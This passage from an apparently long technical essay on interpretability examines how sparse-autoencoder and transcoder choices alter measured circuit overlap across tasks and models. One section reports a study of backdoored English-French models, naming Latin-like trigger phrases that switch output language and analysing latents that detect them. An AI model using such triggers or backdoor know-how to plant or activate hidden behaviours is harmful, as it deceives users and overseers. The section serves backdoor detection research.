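$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and target latents and the averages run over a large dataset. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target fires strongly. Weighting by the target's strength also reduces the influence of weak, polysemantic activations. If the latents never fire together, TWERA is zero however large $V_{ij}$ is. If $V_{ij}$ is 0.5 and the source's weighted average is 3, TWERA is 1.5. For the game latent, ranking connections by TWERA removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a latent for ultimate frisbee.

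But TWERA can also give a high rank to a very small virtual weight if the two latents fire together often enough. For the same reason, it is unlikely to filter out interference from dense latents. If the source fires independently of the target, the fraction equals the source's average activation over all tokens, which is close to zero for a rare latent but not for one that fires on a third of tokens.

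TWERA also misses some of the most important inhibitory connections. Suppose a target latent would have an input of 3, but a source with activation 2 and a virtual weight of −2 lowers it to −1, so the target stays silent. If this happens every time the source fires, the two latents never fire together and TWERA is zero, even though the connection is silencing the target. Ameisen and colleagues found such a circuit in Haiku, in which latents for known people and facts suppress latents for "can't answer". A diagram filtered by TWERA could omit that suppression and make prompts about known and unknown people look more alike than they are.

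Turner and colleagues handle inhibition by computing what the target would have done without the connection:

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - a_i V_{ij}),$$

where $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the target's input before its threshold and $f$ its actual activation. In the example, $f$ is 0 and removing the connection restores the input to 3, so $\Delta f$ is −3 if the threshold is below 3. They combine this change with its effect on the output probabilities to score each connection. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Harmful weights remained among the middle scores, and the full method does not scale easily to large models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains a method to rank the weights instead, and it separated interference from useful weights more cleanly than the alternatives, but only in a version of the toy model.

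A simpler remedy when comparing particular tasks is to restrict the diagram to latents that fire on those tasks. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, keeping only latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems, and could interpret most of the remaining connections. This removes links to latents irrelevant to addition, but two latents that fire on different problems can still have a connection that the model never uses.

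### General-purpose latents as shared machinery

However, latents that appear in every circuit may be real parts of the model that every task uses, and there is good evidence for this. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's layer-25 activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents had no such effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations. Some also have a measurable function. For example, removing the direction of one substantially changed how evenly the model spread probability over possible next tokens. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

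Even if all the shared latents are real, their presence in both circuits doesn't show that the model computes the answers to the two tasks in the same way. Addition and subtraction both require the model to track position and recognise arithmetic. It could handle these steps in the same way for both tasks and still compute the answers by separate mechanisms.

Discarding every dense latent would also be a mistake. At layer 25, about 20% of the dense latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. One latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. When the task is to name a word's first letter, such a latent could help produce the answer.

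Researchers can better separate background from task-specific computation by changing the answer while keeping the format fixed. If 36+59 becomes 36+58, the latent for "this is a math problem" should stay the same, but latents for the final digits should change. Researchers could do this for both tasks, compare only the latents that change, and then use cross-ablation to test whether each task depends on the other's latents. A merged latent could still change in both tasks for different reasons, so they would also need to check that it carries the same information in each.

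## How dictionary width, training method and random seed change measured sharing

A researcher who suspects that splitting or merging has distorted an overlap score can test this directly by changing the dictionary and redrawing the circuits, with the model, prompts and tracing method held fixed. Li and Subramani did this for dictionary width on three tasks. Most other comparisons of dictionaries match individual latents without drawing circuits, so their implications for overlap have to be inferred.

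### Components, neurons and latents in one model

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, the name task, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. For each task, they drew a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, keeping the top-scoring 10% of units. They scored units mainly by attribution patching with integrated gradients, which compares each prompt with a counterpart that has a different answer. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits. To test whether the task depends on this circuit, they ablated it and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

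They first compared whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) with single MLP neurons in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The median Reuse@50%, the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. The specificity gap measures how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. It averaged 0.7 percentage points for components and 29.4 for neurons. Components recur across prompts largely because they recur in every task.

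Latents might have combined the strengths of both. To test this, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, using one dictionary of 16k latents for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. At each layer they picked the SAE with L0 closest to 100, and they held its reconstruction error fixed during ablations.

| Gemma-2-2B | Components | Neurons | Latents |
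|---|---|---|---|
| Units available | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Reuse@50% | 91 to 100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap (% of baseline accuracy) | −0.2 | 29.7 | 28.3 |

Latents behaved much like neurons. Their circuits were about a tenth the size (226 latents on average, against 2,242 neurons) but only slightly more consistent, and most of that advantage came from Addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Without Addition, the averages would be about 12.6% and 10.5%. Reuse of latents was 29% on CopyColors, 22% on the name task, and between 2% and 5% on Boolean logic and the two ARC tasks.

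Feature splitting alone doesn't explain these low numbers, because reuse is even lower for neurons, which don't come from a dictionary. Some of the variation must also come from the prompts. Two ARC questions may be about different areas of science, so their circuits should contain different latents even if the model chooses between the answers in the same way. The circuits are also large. The method gave a nonzero score to between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per prompt, so the top 10% is at least 1,000 latents, many more than a pruned attribution graph usually has. Latents near the cutoff may be included largely by chance.

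The few latents that recur can strongly affect accuracy. Ablating a task's own latents removed all of the model's accuracy on Addition and 55% to 72% of it on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Ablating another task's latents removed 26% to 31% on these four tasks. So a task can have a mechanism of its own even when reuse is low. The loss from ablating other tasks' latents also shows that the tasks depend on some of the same latents, or at least on latents whose removal disturbs more than one task.

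The name task gives the clearest reason not to infer a shared mechanism from a count of shared latents. Ablating all 256 latents in its circuit left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani ablated the top 10% of latents for each individual prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least about 160,000. They conclude that the 256 common latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

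I find the second half of that conclusion more secure than the first.

A latent gets a score only if its activation differs between the prompt and its counterpart, which in this task is the same template with the two names swapped. So the 256 latents must respond at least slightly to the names. They could be template latents whose strength shifts a little with the names, or carry name information that the model also has elsewhere. Either way, the 22% reuse on this task comes entirely from latents the model doesn't need. The latents that differ from prompt to prompt could reflect different mechanisms, or one mechanism acting on different names.

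### Quadrupling the width

To test whether splitting explains the low reuse, Li and Subramani switched to Gemma Scope SAEs with 65k latents per layer (1.7 million in total) for the three tasks with the highest reuse. If common latents were being split into narrower variants for different contexts, reuse should have been clearly lower in a dictionary four times as wide. Instead, reuse stayed the same on CopyColors and the name task and fell slightly on Addition.

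This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against splitting as the main cause of low reuse. But it covers one model and three tasks, and Reuse@50% is not very sensitive to splitting. If a latent that appears in the circuits of all 1,000 prompts splits into one variant for 600 of them and another for 400, the first variant still passes the 50% threshold, so the split lowers reuse on only 400 prompts. A latent that appears on 40% of prompts is already below the threshold, so splitting it removes nothing from the common set. With reuse between 22% and 41%, most of each circuit already consists of latents below the threshold.

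The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Boolean logic and ARC have the lowest reuse, so splitting may already have lowered their measured reuse the most at 16k. Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent had already split at 4,096 latents, though in a much smaller model. Starting the comparison from a narrower dictionary would give more information about splits that are complete by 16k.

Circuit size may also have changed with width. Because Li and Subramani kept 10% of the latents with nonzero scores, a dictionary with more active latents on a prompt would produce a larger circuit. If the number of latents with nonzero scores rose from 12,000 to 18,000, the circuit would grow from 1,200 latents to 1,800, and the added latents would have lower scores. This could raise or lower reuse. Keeping a fixed number of latents, or enough to account for a fixed share of the effect, would help separate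 changes in width from changes in circuit size.

### Whether any width is the right one

If some width gave the correct list of features, researchers could settle these disputes by using it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any width does. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

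To test completeness, they added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it is novel, meaning it carries information the narrow SAE lacks. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the narrow SAE already represents that information, and the combined dictionary counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 small they treated a latent as novel if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the narrow SAE.

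By this rule, 657 of the latents in an SAE with 1,536 latents had no close match in one with 768. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Widening a dictionary therefore captures new features as well as splitting existing latents. Suppose both prompts in the example with 8 shared latents out of 12 contain "make sure". Adding the new latent to both circuits raises the overlap from 8/12 (0.67) to 9/13 (0.69). If only one prompt contains the phrase, the overlap falls to 8/13 (0.62). A change in overlap between two widths could come from splitting, merging or newly captured features.

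To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of 4 active for each of the 49,152 original latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The decompositions carry information about the latents, since a language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

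Such decompositions could reveal sharing that ordinary overlap misses. Suppose one prompt activates the Einstein latent and another activates a latent for a different German physicist. These count as different units, so their overlap is zero. If each latent breaks into four meta-latents and three of these are common to both, their overlap is 3/5. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the rest may include what distinguishes the two physicists. The broader units would suit the task of naming a profession, but a question about Einstein's birthplace depends on who he was.

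Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical set, and they advise researchers to try several and choose the one that suits their task. That works well when the task has its own measure of success, such as classification accuracy. It is riskier when the task is to decide whether two circuits are the same, because a researcher who tries several widths may keep the one that gives the expected answer. Choosing the width in advance or reporting the overlap at every width would be safer.

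### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

The random seed determines the weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different seeds. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

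SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131k latents, and 42% for Pythia-160M with 32k latents. Across nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. The shared fraction fell with more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings, such as a latent for abbreviated names in US Supreme Court citations. A sensible label therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would produce the same latent.

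These numbers would be a serious problem for two research groups comparing circuits from dictionaries trained with different seeds. If each group's circuit had 10 latents and only 3 had a counterpart in the other group's dictionary, the overlap for the same prompt in the same model would be at most 3/17, or 0.18. Comparing two prompts within one dictionary is less sensitive to the seed, since both circuits draw on the same list of latents. The seed affects that comparison only if different runs split or merge features differently.

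In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They estimated how often each latent in one SAE has a close match in another, defined as a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. Around half the latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in 5% or fewer. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, probably because the criterion was looser, since it ignores the encoder, and because the model and width differed.

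Removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they fire. This is reassuring for circuits made of the most influential latents. However, the test measured average next-token prediction, not performance on a particular task. Unstable latents tend to respond to surface details such as substrings, capital letters and punctuation, so a task like naming a word's first letter could depend on them more than usual.

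The individual latents change with the seed, but the space they span stays much the same. This is probably because some features lie in a low-dimensional region, where many sets of directions can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 features, 20 of them in a single plane. Each SAE recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but a latent for the plane matched one in another SAE only about a quarter of the time.

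This could change the measured overlap between two prompts. Suppose the prompts produce activations at 20 and 40 degrees in such a plane, and the nearest latent fires for each. In an SAE with latents at 0 and 60 degrees, the prompts activate different latents. In another SAE with latents at 30 and 90 degrees, both prompts activate the latent at 30. The model's activations are identical, and only the SAE's seed has changed. Comparing the subspaces that the latents span would give the same result with both SAEs.

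Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about consistency and argue that researchers should measure it routinely. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averages the similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are decoder vectors, $n$ is the number of latents in each dictionary and $M$ ranges over all possible pairings. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on language-model activations. This doesn't mean that 80% of the latents were the same. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7.

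Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If every activation is an exact combination of $k$ latents, and no two such combinations give the same activation, then suitable data determines the dictionary up to the order and scale of its latents. In a toy problem with 16 true features and 3 active at a time, TopK SAEs with the right number of latents and the right $k$ recovered the features with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. Real dictionaries don't meet these conditions, because they leave reconstruction error and nobody knows the right $k$ or width. The theorem's guarantee also relies on a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, which is more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 latents with 64 active, though fewer may be enough in practice.

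Results can also be consistent across seeds and still be wrong. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so two prompts could have the same misleadingly low overlap in every dictionary. Repeating a comparison with several seeds can reveal errors that depend on chance, but not errors that result from the training objective. Researchers who use Gemma Scope can't make even this check with the public SAEs, because its makers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for the entire collection.

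### Training methods and overlap across tasks

Seed dependence varies with the training method. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison at 16,384 latents, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 had 0.3% unstable latents and 81% stable ones. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 64 had 9.8% unstable and 52% stable, and a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 58 fell in between. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' toy result, where TopK did better, but the SAEs in that experiment had the correct width and number of active features. The ReLU SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE but explained less of the variance in the activations (83% compared with 89%).

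The training method also affects how much sharing a researcher finds between tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65k latents. They used four tasks that the model has to learn from its prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, choosing a label from trigger words, applying a rule about invented categories, and translating a word. For each task, they selected the latents that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of prompts, and also required this to hold across most families of prompts.

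The highest overlap between two tasks was 0.40 for TopK, 0.36 for Matryoshka and 0.13 for ReLU. Taken at face value, the model reuses latents across tasks about three times as much under TopK as under ReLU. But the sets differ greatly in size, which limits how high the Jaccard index can go. The reported sizes and overlaps imply the following numbers of shared latents:

| SAE | Tasks | Latents per task | Shared | Jaccard index | Share of smaller set |
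|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Labels and rules | 25 and 78 | 12 | 0.13 | 48% |
| Matryoshka | Labels and rules | 14 and 20 | 8 | 0.31 | 57% |
| Matryoshka | Labels and translation | 14 and 16 | 8 | 0.36 | 57% |
| TopK | Copying and labels | 5 and 9 | 4 | 0.40 | 80% |

The two rows for labels and rules compare the same tasks in the same model. Matryoshka has more than twice the Jaccard index of ReLU, but ReLU has more shared latents, and the shared latents make up a fairly similar fraction of the smaller set in both rows. Even if the ReLU set for rules had contained all 25 label latents, the index would have been only 25/78, or 0.32. Unequal set sizes therefore explain much of this difference. The TopK figure is still higher after adjusting for set size, but it comes from sets of 5 and 9 latents, so one latent more or less would change it noticeably.

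Hoang and colleagues checked that the selected latents matter by ablating them on prompts the model had answered correctly. Removing the 9 TopK latents for the label task reduced accuracy to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% after removing 9 others with similar activity. Removing the 25 ReLU latents reduced it only to 76.5%. The ReLU set probably includes more latents that are active but unimportant, or misses important ones that are active on fewer than 90% of prompts. The overlap scores are therefore based on sets that account for different amounts of each task.

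The selection rule could also favour latents that are active on nearly all text, since it doesn't require a latent to be rarer outside the task. The three SAEs differ in sparsity as well as training method, so it isn't clear which explains the remaining gap. A better test would match the SAEs on L0, select the same number of latents for each task by their effect on the answer, and compare overlap.

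### More shared latents between languages in a larger model

Comparing two models is harder to interpret, because each model needs its own dictionary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. They recorded which CLT latents were active anywhere in English paragraphs and in their French and Chinese translations. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed the Jaccard index between the two sets of latents. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

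Latents in the middle layers were shared between languages more often than those near the input or output. The overlap was higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between Chinese and the other two languages. This suggests that larger models represent more of their input in a form that doesn't depend on the language.

The dictionaries could produce some of this difference. A dictionary can represent "small" in French text with one combined latent or with separate latents for smallness and for French, as with "the" in machine learning text. The French and Chinese versions share the smallness latent if the latents are separate, but share nothing if they are combined. Which form a dictionary learns depends on its width, its sparsity and how often each combination occurs in its training text. All of these can differ between the two models' dictionaries even if the models' representations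 do not.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. If Haiku's dictionary had more latents, it might split more features, which would reduce its overlap and make the finding conservative. But a larger model probably has more features too, so Haiku's dictionary could have fewer latents per feature and merge more features, which would raise the overlap.

The baseline helps with latents that fire on almost everything, because unrelated paragraphs share those too, but it doesn't help with latents that have split by language, because those are missing from the overlap of both translated and unrelated paragraphs. Training dictionaries of several widths and sparsities for each model would make the comparison stronger. If Haiku had the higher overlap at every setting, the dictionaries would be unlikely to explain the difference.

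The measure also compares representations rather than circuits. Two translations could activate the same latents even if the model connects those latents differently for each translation. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to find a similar pattern in attention heads and MLP blocks.

### Backdoor triggers in a 1B and an 8B model

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a rare input sets off. It studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models that its makers trained to switch language after a trigger phrase. The model continues an English prompt in French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

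Antoun and colleagues measured how well each latent in each residual-stream SAE separates the end of a trigger from ordinary text and translation requests. They kept latents with an F1 of at least 0.8 and computed the Jaccard index between the French and German sets. In the 1-billion-parameter model, no latent was in both sets at any of the 10 layers they could compare. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 layers had shared latents, and the mean Jaccard index was 0.37. They suggest that the larger model has a reusable component for detecting triggers.

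The smaller model's dictionary had 65k latents and the larger model's had 131k. If a wider dictionary only split more latents, this difference would make the finding stronger. But Antoun and colleagues' results show that changing the dictionary can change whether two triggers share a best detector, even in the same model and layer. At layer 15 of the 8B model, with an L0 of 1, the same latent was the best detector for the French and German triggers when the dictionary had 32k latents, but the triggers had different best detectors when it had 131k.

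Sparsity also changed the answer. With an L0 of 5, the triggers had the same best detector at both widths. But those dictionaries are a poor guide to the mechanism, because when the model ran on their reconstructions, the French trigger stopped working and the German one worked on at most a third of prompts. Two sets with different best detectors may still overlap, because each can contain several latents with nearly perfect scores.

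At an L0 of 1, which is extremely low, only about one latent is active per token, so the dictionary has little room to represent a trigger, its target language and the surrounding text separately. It comes close to sorting activations into groups, and two triggers share a latent when they fall into the same group. The triggers could share a group in the 8B model but not in the 1B model because the models differ, or because their dictionaries group activations differently.

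A shared latent might also have nothing to do with backdoors. Both triggers are three-word, Latin-like phrases, and the comparison texts contained neither. A latent that fires on any such phrase at the end of an English prompt could therefore score well for both triggers. Adding an invented Latin phrase that triggers nothing would test this. Another test is to ablate only the shared latents and see whether both language switches stop. For the size comparison, the next step is to repeat the count in both models over the same range of widths and sparsities, with several seeds for each.

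## Autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders compared

Changing a dictionary's width or seed changes which latents it contains, and changing its type also changes what a latent stands for. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Texas and another for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model may represent "Texas" in its middle layers on both prompts, but only the Dallas prompt requires an MLP block to derive it.

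An SAE on the residual stream would probably have the same "Texas" latent active on both prompts, because SAE latents describe what the stream contains, regardless of how it got there. A transcoder latent represents part of one MLP block's computation, so a latent that turns "Dallas" into "Texas" would be active only on the Dallas prompt. Both results would be right, because the prompts share a piece of information but not the step that produced it.

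A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent can represent part of one block's computation or a computation spread over several layers. Each of its outgoing edges in an attribution graph sums the effects of all its decoders between the source and the target, so the edge alone doesn't show which layers contributed to the effect.

### One feature counted many times

Many features persist from layer to layer, and each layer's dictionary can learn its own latent for them. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced such features in Gemma 2 2B. They compared each latent in a residual-stream SAE with its closest matches in the previous layer's residual stream and in the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. If only the match in the previous residual stream was active, the layer had probably just passed the feature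 on. Such cases became more common from about layer 16, and fewer new features appeared after layer 18.

Li and Subramani's circuits for the same model contained residual-stream latents from all 26 layers. A feature that persists through ten layers could appear as ten latents in a circuit, and their reuse scores would give it ten times the weight of a feature that appears once. This could raise or lower the scores, depending on whether the persistent features are the ones that circuits share.

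*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that per-layer transcoders also tend to learn such a feature again at each layer. For example, a CLT collapsed the path of seven Copenhagen latents into layer 1.

To see what this does to overlap, suppose the CLT needs one latent for each city and per-layer transcoders need seven. Take two prompts that both mention Copenhagen but otherwise have little in common. In the CLT, each circuit has 10 latents, of which 3 are shared, including the one for Copenhagen. Now take two prompts that the model handles almost identically, except that one is about Copenhagen and the other about Oslo. Their CLT circuits have 10 latents each and share 8, as in the earlier worked example. Replacing each city latent with a chain of seven gives these overlaps:

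| Pair of prompts | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Same city, mostly different mechanism | 3/17 = 0.18 | 9/23 = 0.39 |
| Different cities, mostly the same mechanism | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/24 = 0.33 |

The second pair scores as far more similar with the CLT, while the first pair scores slightly higher with the per-layer transcoders. A long chain of latents gives extra weight to whatever it represents, whether or not the prompts share it. Researchers could reduce this extra weight by counting each chain once, but they would need a rule for deciding which latents belong to each chain.

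Chains also make circuits fragile. If the dictionary misses one Copenhagen latent on one prompt, a researcher may be unable to trace the path further back, so everything upstream is left out of that circuit. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking and give it as one reason to prefer a CLT.

### Shorter paths and higher scores

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders for their 18-layer model. The CLT and the full set each had 10 million latents. In the graphs for an analogy prompt about capitals, paths from input tokens to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

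They also scored how much of a graph's influence runs through latents rather than error nodes. The replacement score counts only paths from the input tokens to the output that avoid error nodes entirely. On a representative prompt, it was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from something other than error nodes. It was almost the same for both, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders.

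Path length may explain most of the difference in replacement scores. If about 0.80 of the input is free of error at each step in the CLT, then $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ is still free of error after 2.3 steps. The same calculation for per-layer transcoders, with 0.78 per step and 3.7 steps, gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both results are close to the measured scores. This check is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that the CLT accounts for each step about as well as per-layer transcoders do and has fewer steps.

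That is an advantage if the missing steps only repeated a feature. If some were real steps in the model's computation, the CLT scores better for omitting them. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and latents for the city and the country then reinforce one another through later layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the model works this way.

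The CLT also has an advantage in this comparison because it has many more decoder weights for the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues found the CLT better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and comparable on others when both used the same amount of training compute.

### How a CLT can skip a step

The paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a small network whose true circuit is known. The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It has to give a positive answer when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first MLP layer computes

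$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and its second computes

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$. If $c=1$ and $d=-1$ as well, then $g=1$ and $i=1+1-1=1$. If only one pair differs, $i=0$.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a CLT trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. It had a separate first-layer latent for each of the four input combinations that give a positive answer. One such latent could be $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, which is 1 for the combination above and 0 for the other fifteen. Since a CLT latent can write to later layers, it can supply $e$, $g$ and $i$ together. A per-layer transcoder can't do this, because only a second-layer latent can write $i$.

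The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. In the CLT design of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty on a latent depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Ignoring the penalty's curvature, a latent that writes a vector of length 1 at each of two layers has a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, while two latents that each write one such vector at a single layer have a total penalty of 2. Over $N$ layers the penalties are $\sqrt{N}$ and $N$, and the curvature widens the gap. In a TopK CLT, writing to more layers adds no penalty.

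The toy network also shows how the shortcut could hide a shared step, although the paper doesn't measure overlap. The network uses $e$, $g$ and $i$ on the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, and $e$, $h$ and $i$ on $(1,-1,-1,1)$. Both circuits include $e$, which checks that $a$ differs from $b$, and the final step $i$, so the true overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The CLT uses a different latent for each input, so its circuits don't show either step as shared, and their overlap is zero.

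The same could happen with facts. If a model answers questions about Dallas and Houston by first working out "Texas", a CLT might learn one shortcut from Dallas to Austin and another from Houston to Austin. The model would then appear to have memorised each answer separately. Shortcuts could also make different circuits look alike. If the model had memorised the answer about Dallas but worked out the one about Houston through "Texas", both circuits would look like memorisation.

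Evidence from language models is weaker because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly the same number at every layer. One would expect this difference if early CLT latents were replacing computation that the model does in later layers, but features that really persist from layer 0 would also produce it.

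Per-layer transcoders and a CLT disagree more clearly in a case study of Gemma-2-2B. The model completes a memorised line of the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer transcoders gave a circuit with latents for forms of "sell" and other latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents also fired on a made-up licence, and suppressing them on the real one changed the model's prediction to "selling". The CLT had no counterpart to the verb latents. Its circuit ran mainly from the first two layers to "sell", as though the model had simply memorised the line.

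A researcher comparing the two licences would therefore find a shared grammatical step with only one type of dictionary. Suppressing the verb latents changed the model's own output, which supports the per-layer account. But the two dictionaries had different makers, so the latents may be missing for a reason other than dictionary type. The paper calls its language-model evidence preliminary.

CLTs do keep some intermediate steps. When Lindsey and colleagues used one to trace the question about Dallas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the circuit included a group of "Texas" latents. The toy result is a good reason to doubt a CLT circuit that seems to be missing a step, but not one where the step is present and passes an intervention test.

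*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers another hint that latents writing across layers may be unfaithful. In two public cross-layer transcoders, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single MLP neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). However, a latent that correctly summarised several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

### Memorising an input that the model treats normally

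Even a transcoder for a single layer can reproduce the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

The natural transcoder has two latents for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values. Training on random inputs produced almost exactly these latents. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, in the training data.

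When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder gained a latent that fires on $p$ and writes $p$. The ordinary latents for the first three coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$. The layer being imitated does not treat $p$ specially, but the new latent lets the transcoder use one latent instead of three on a common input. The effect depended on the product of how often $p$ recurred and how strongly training favoured sparsity.

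A second input has 1 in its first two coordinates and zero elsewhere. The layer does the same thing to those two coordinates on this input as on $p$, and with the natural latents the overlap between the two inputs is 2/3. If the memorising latent fires only on $p$ and the ordinary latents fire only on the second input, the overlap is zero.

A passage that recurs in a dictionary's training data may get latents of its own, even if the model processes it by the same rules as another passage. In real training data, likely examples are licences, famous quotations and website boilerplate. The model has very likely memorised the MIT licence, but a CLT could also represent it as one memorised string because the licence recurs in the CLT's own training data. A circuit made of memorising latents therefore doesn't show whether the model or the dictionary memorised the text.

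One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that gives how much each output changes with each input. At $p$, the true layer's Jacobian is diagonal, since each output depends only on its own coordinate. With the memorising latent, each of the first three outputs depends on all three inputs. Olah added the penalty

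$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2,$$

and the memorising latent disappeared, although some of the ordinary latents remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the results as very preliminary and wouldn't want a perfect match in a real model, where superposition probably adds many small slopes that don't matter.

SAEs don't carry this risk because they reconstruct activations without replacing the model's computation. When Marks and colleagues spliced SAEs into a model, one latent affected another through the model's own layers, not through an imitation of them. SAEs can still split and merge features, though.

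### Steps that lie in attention

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

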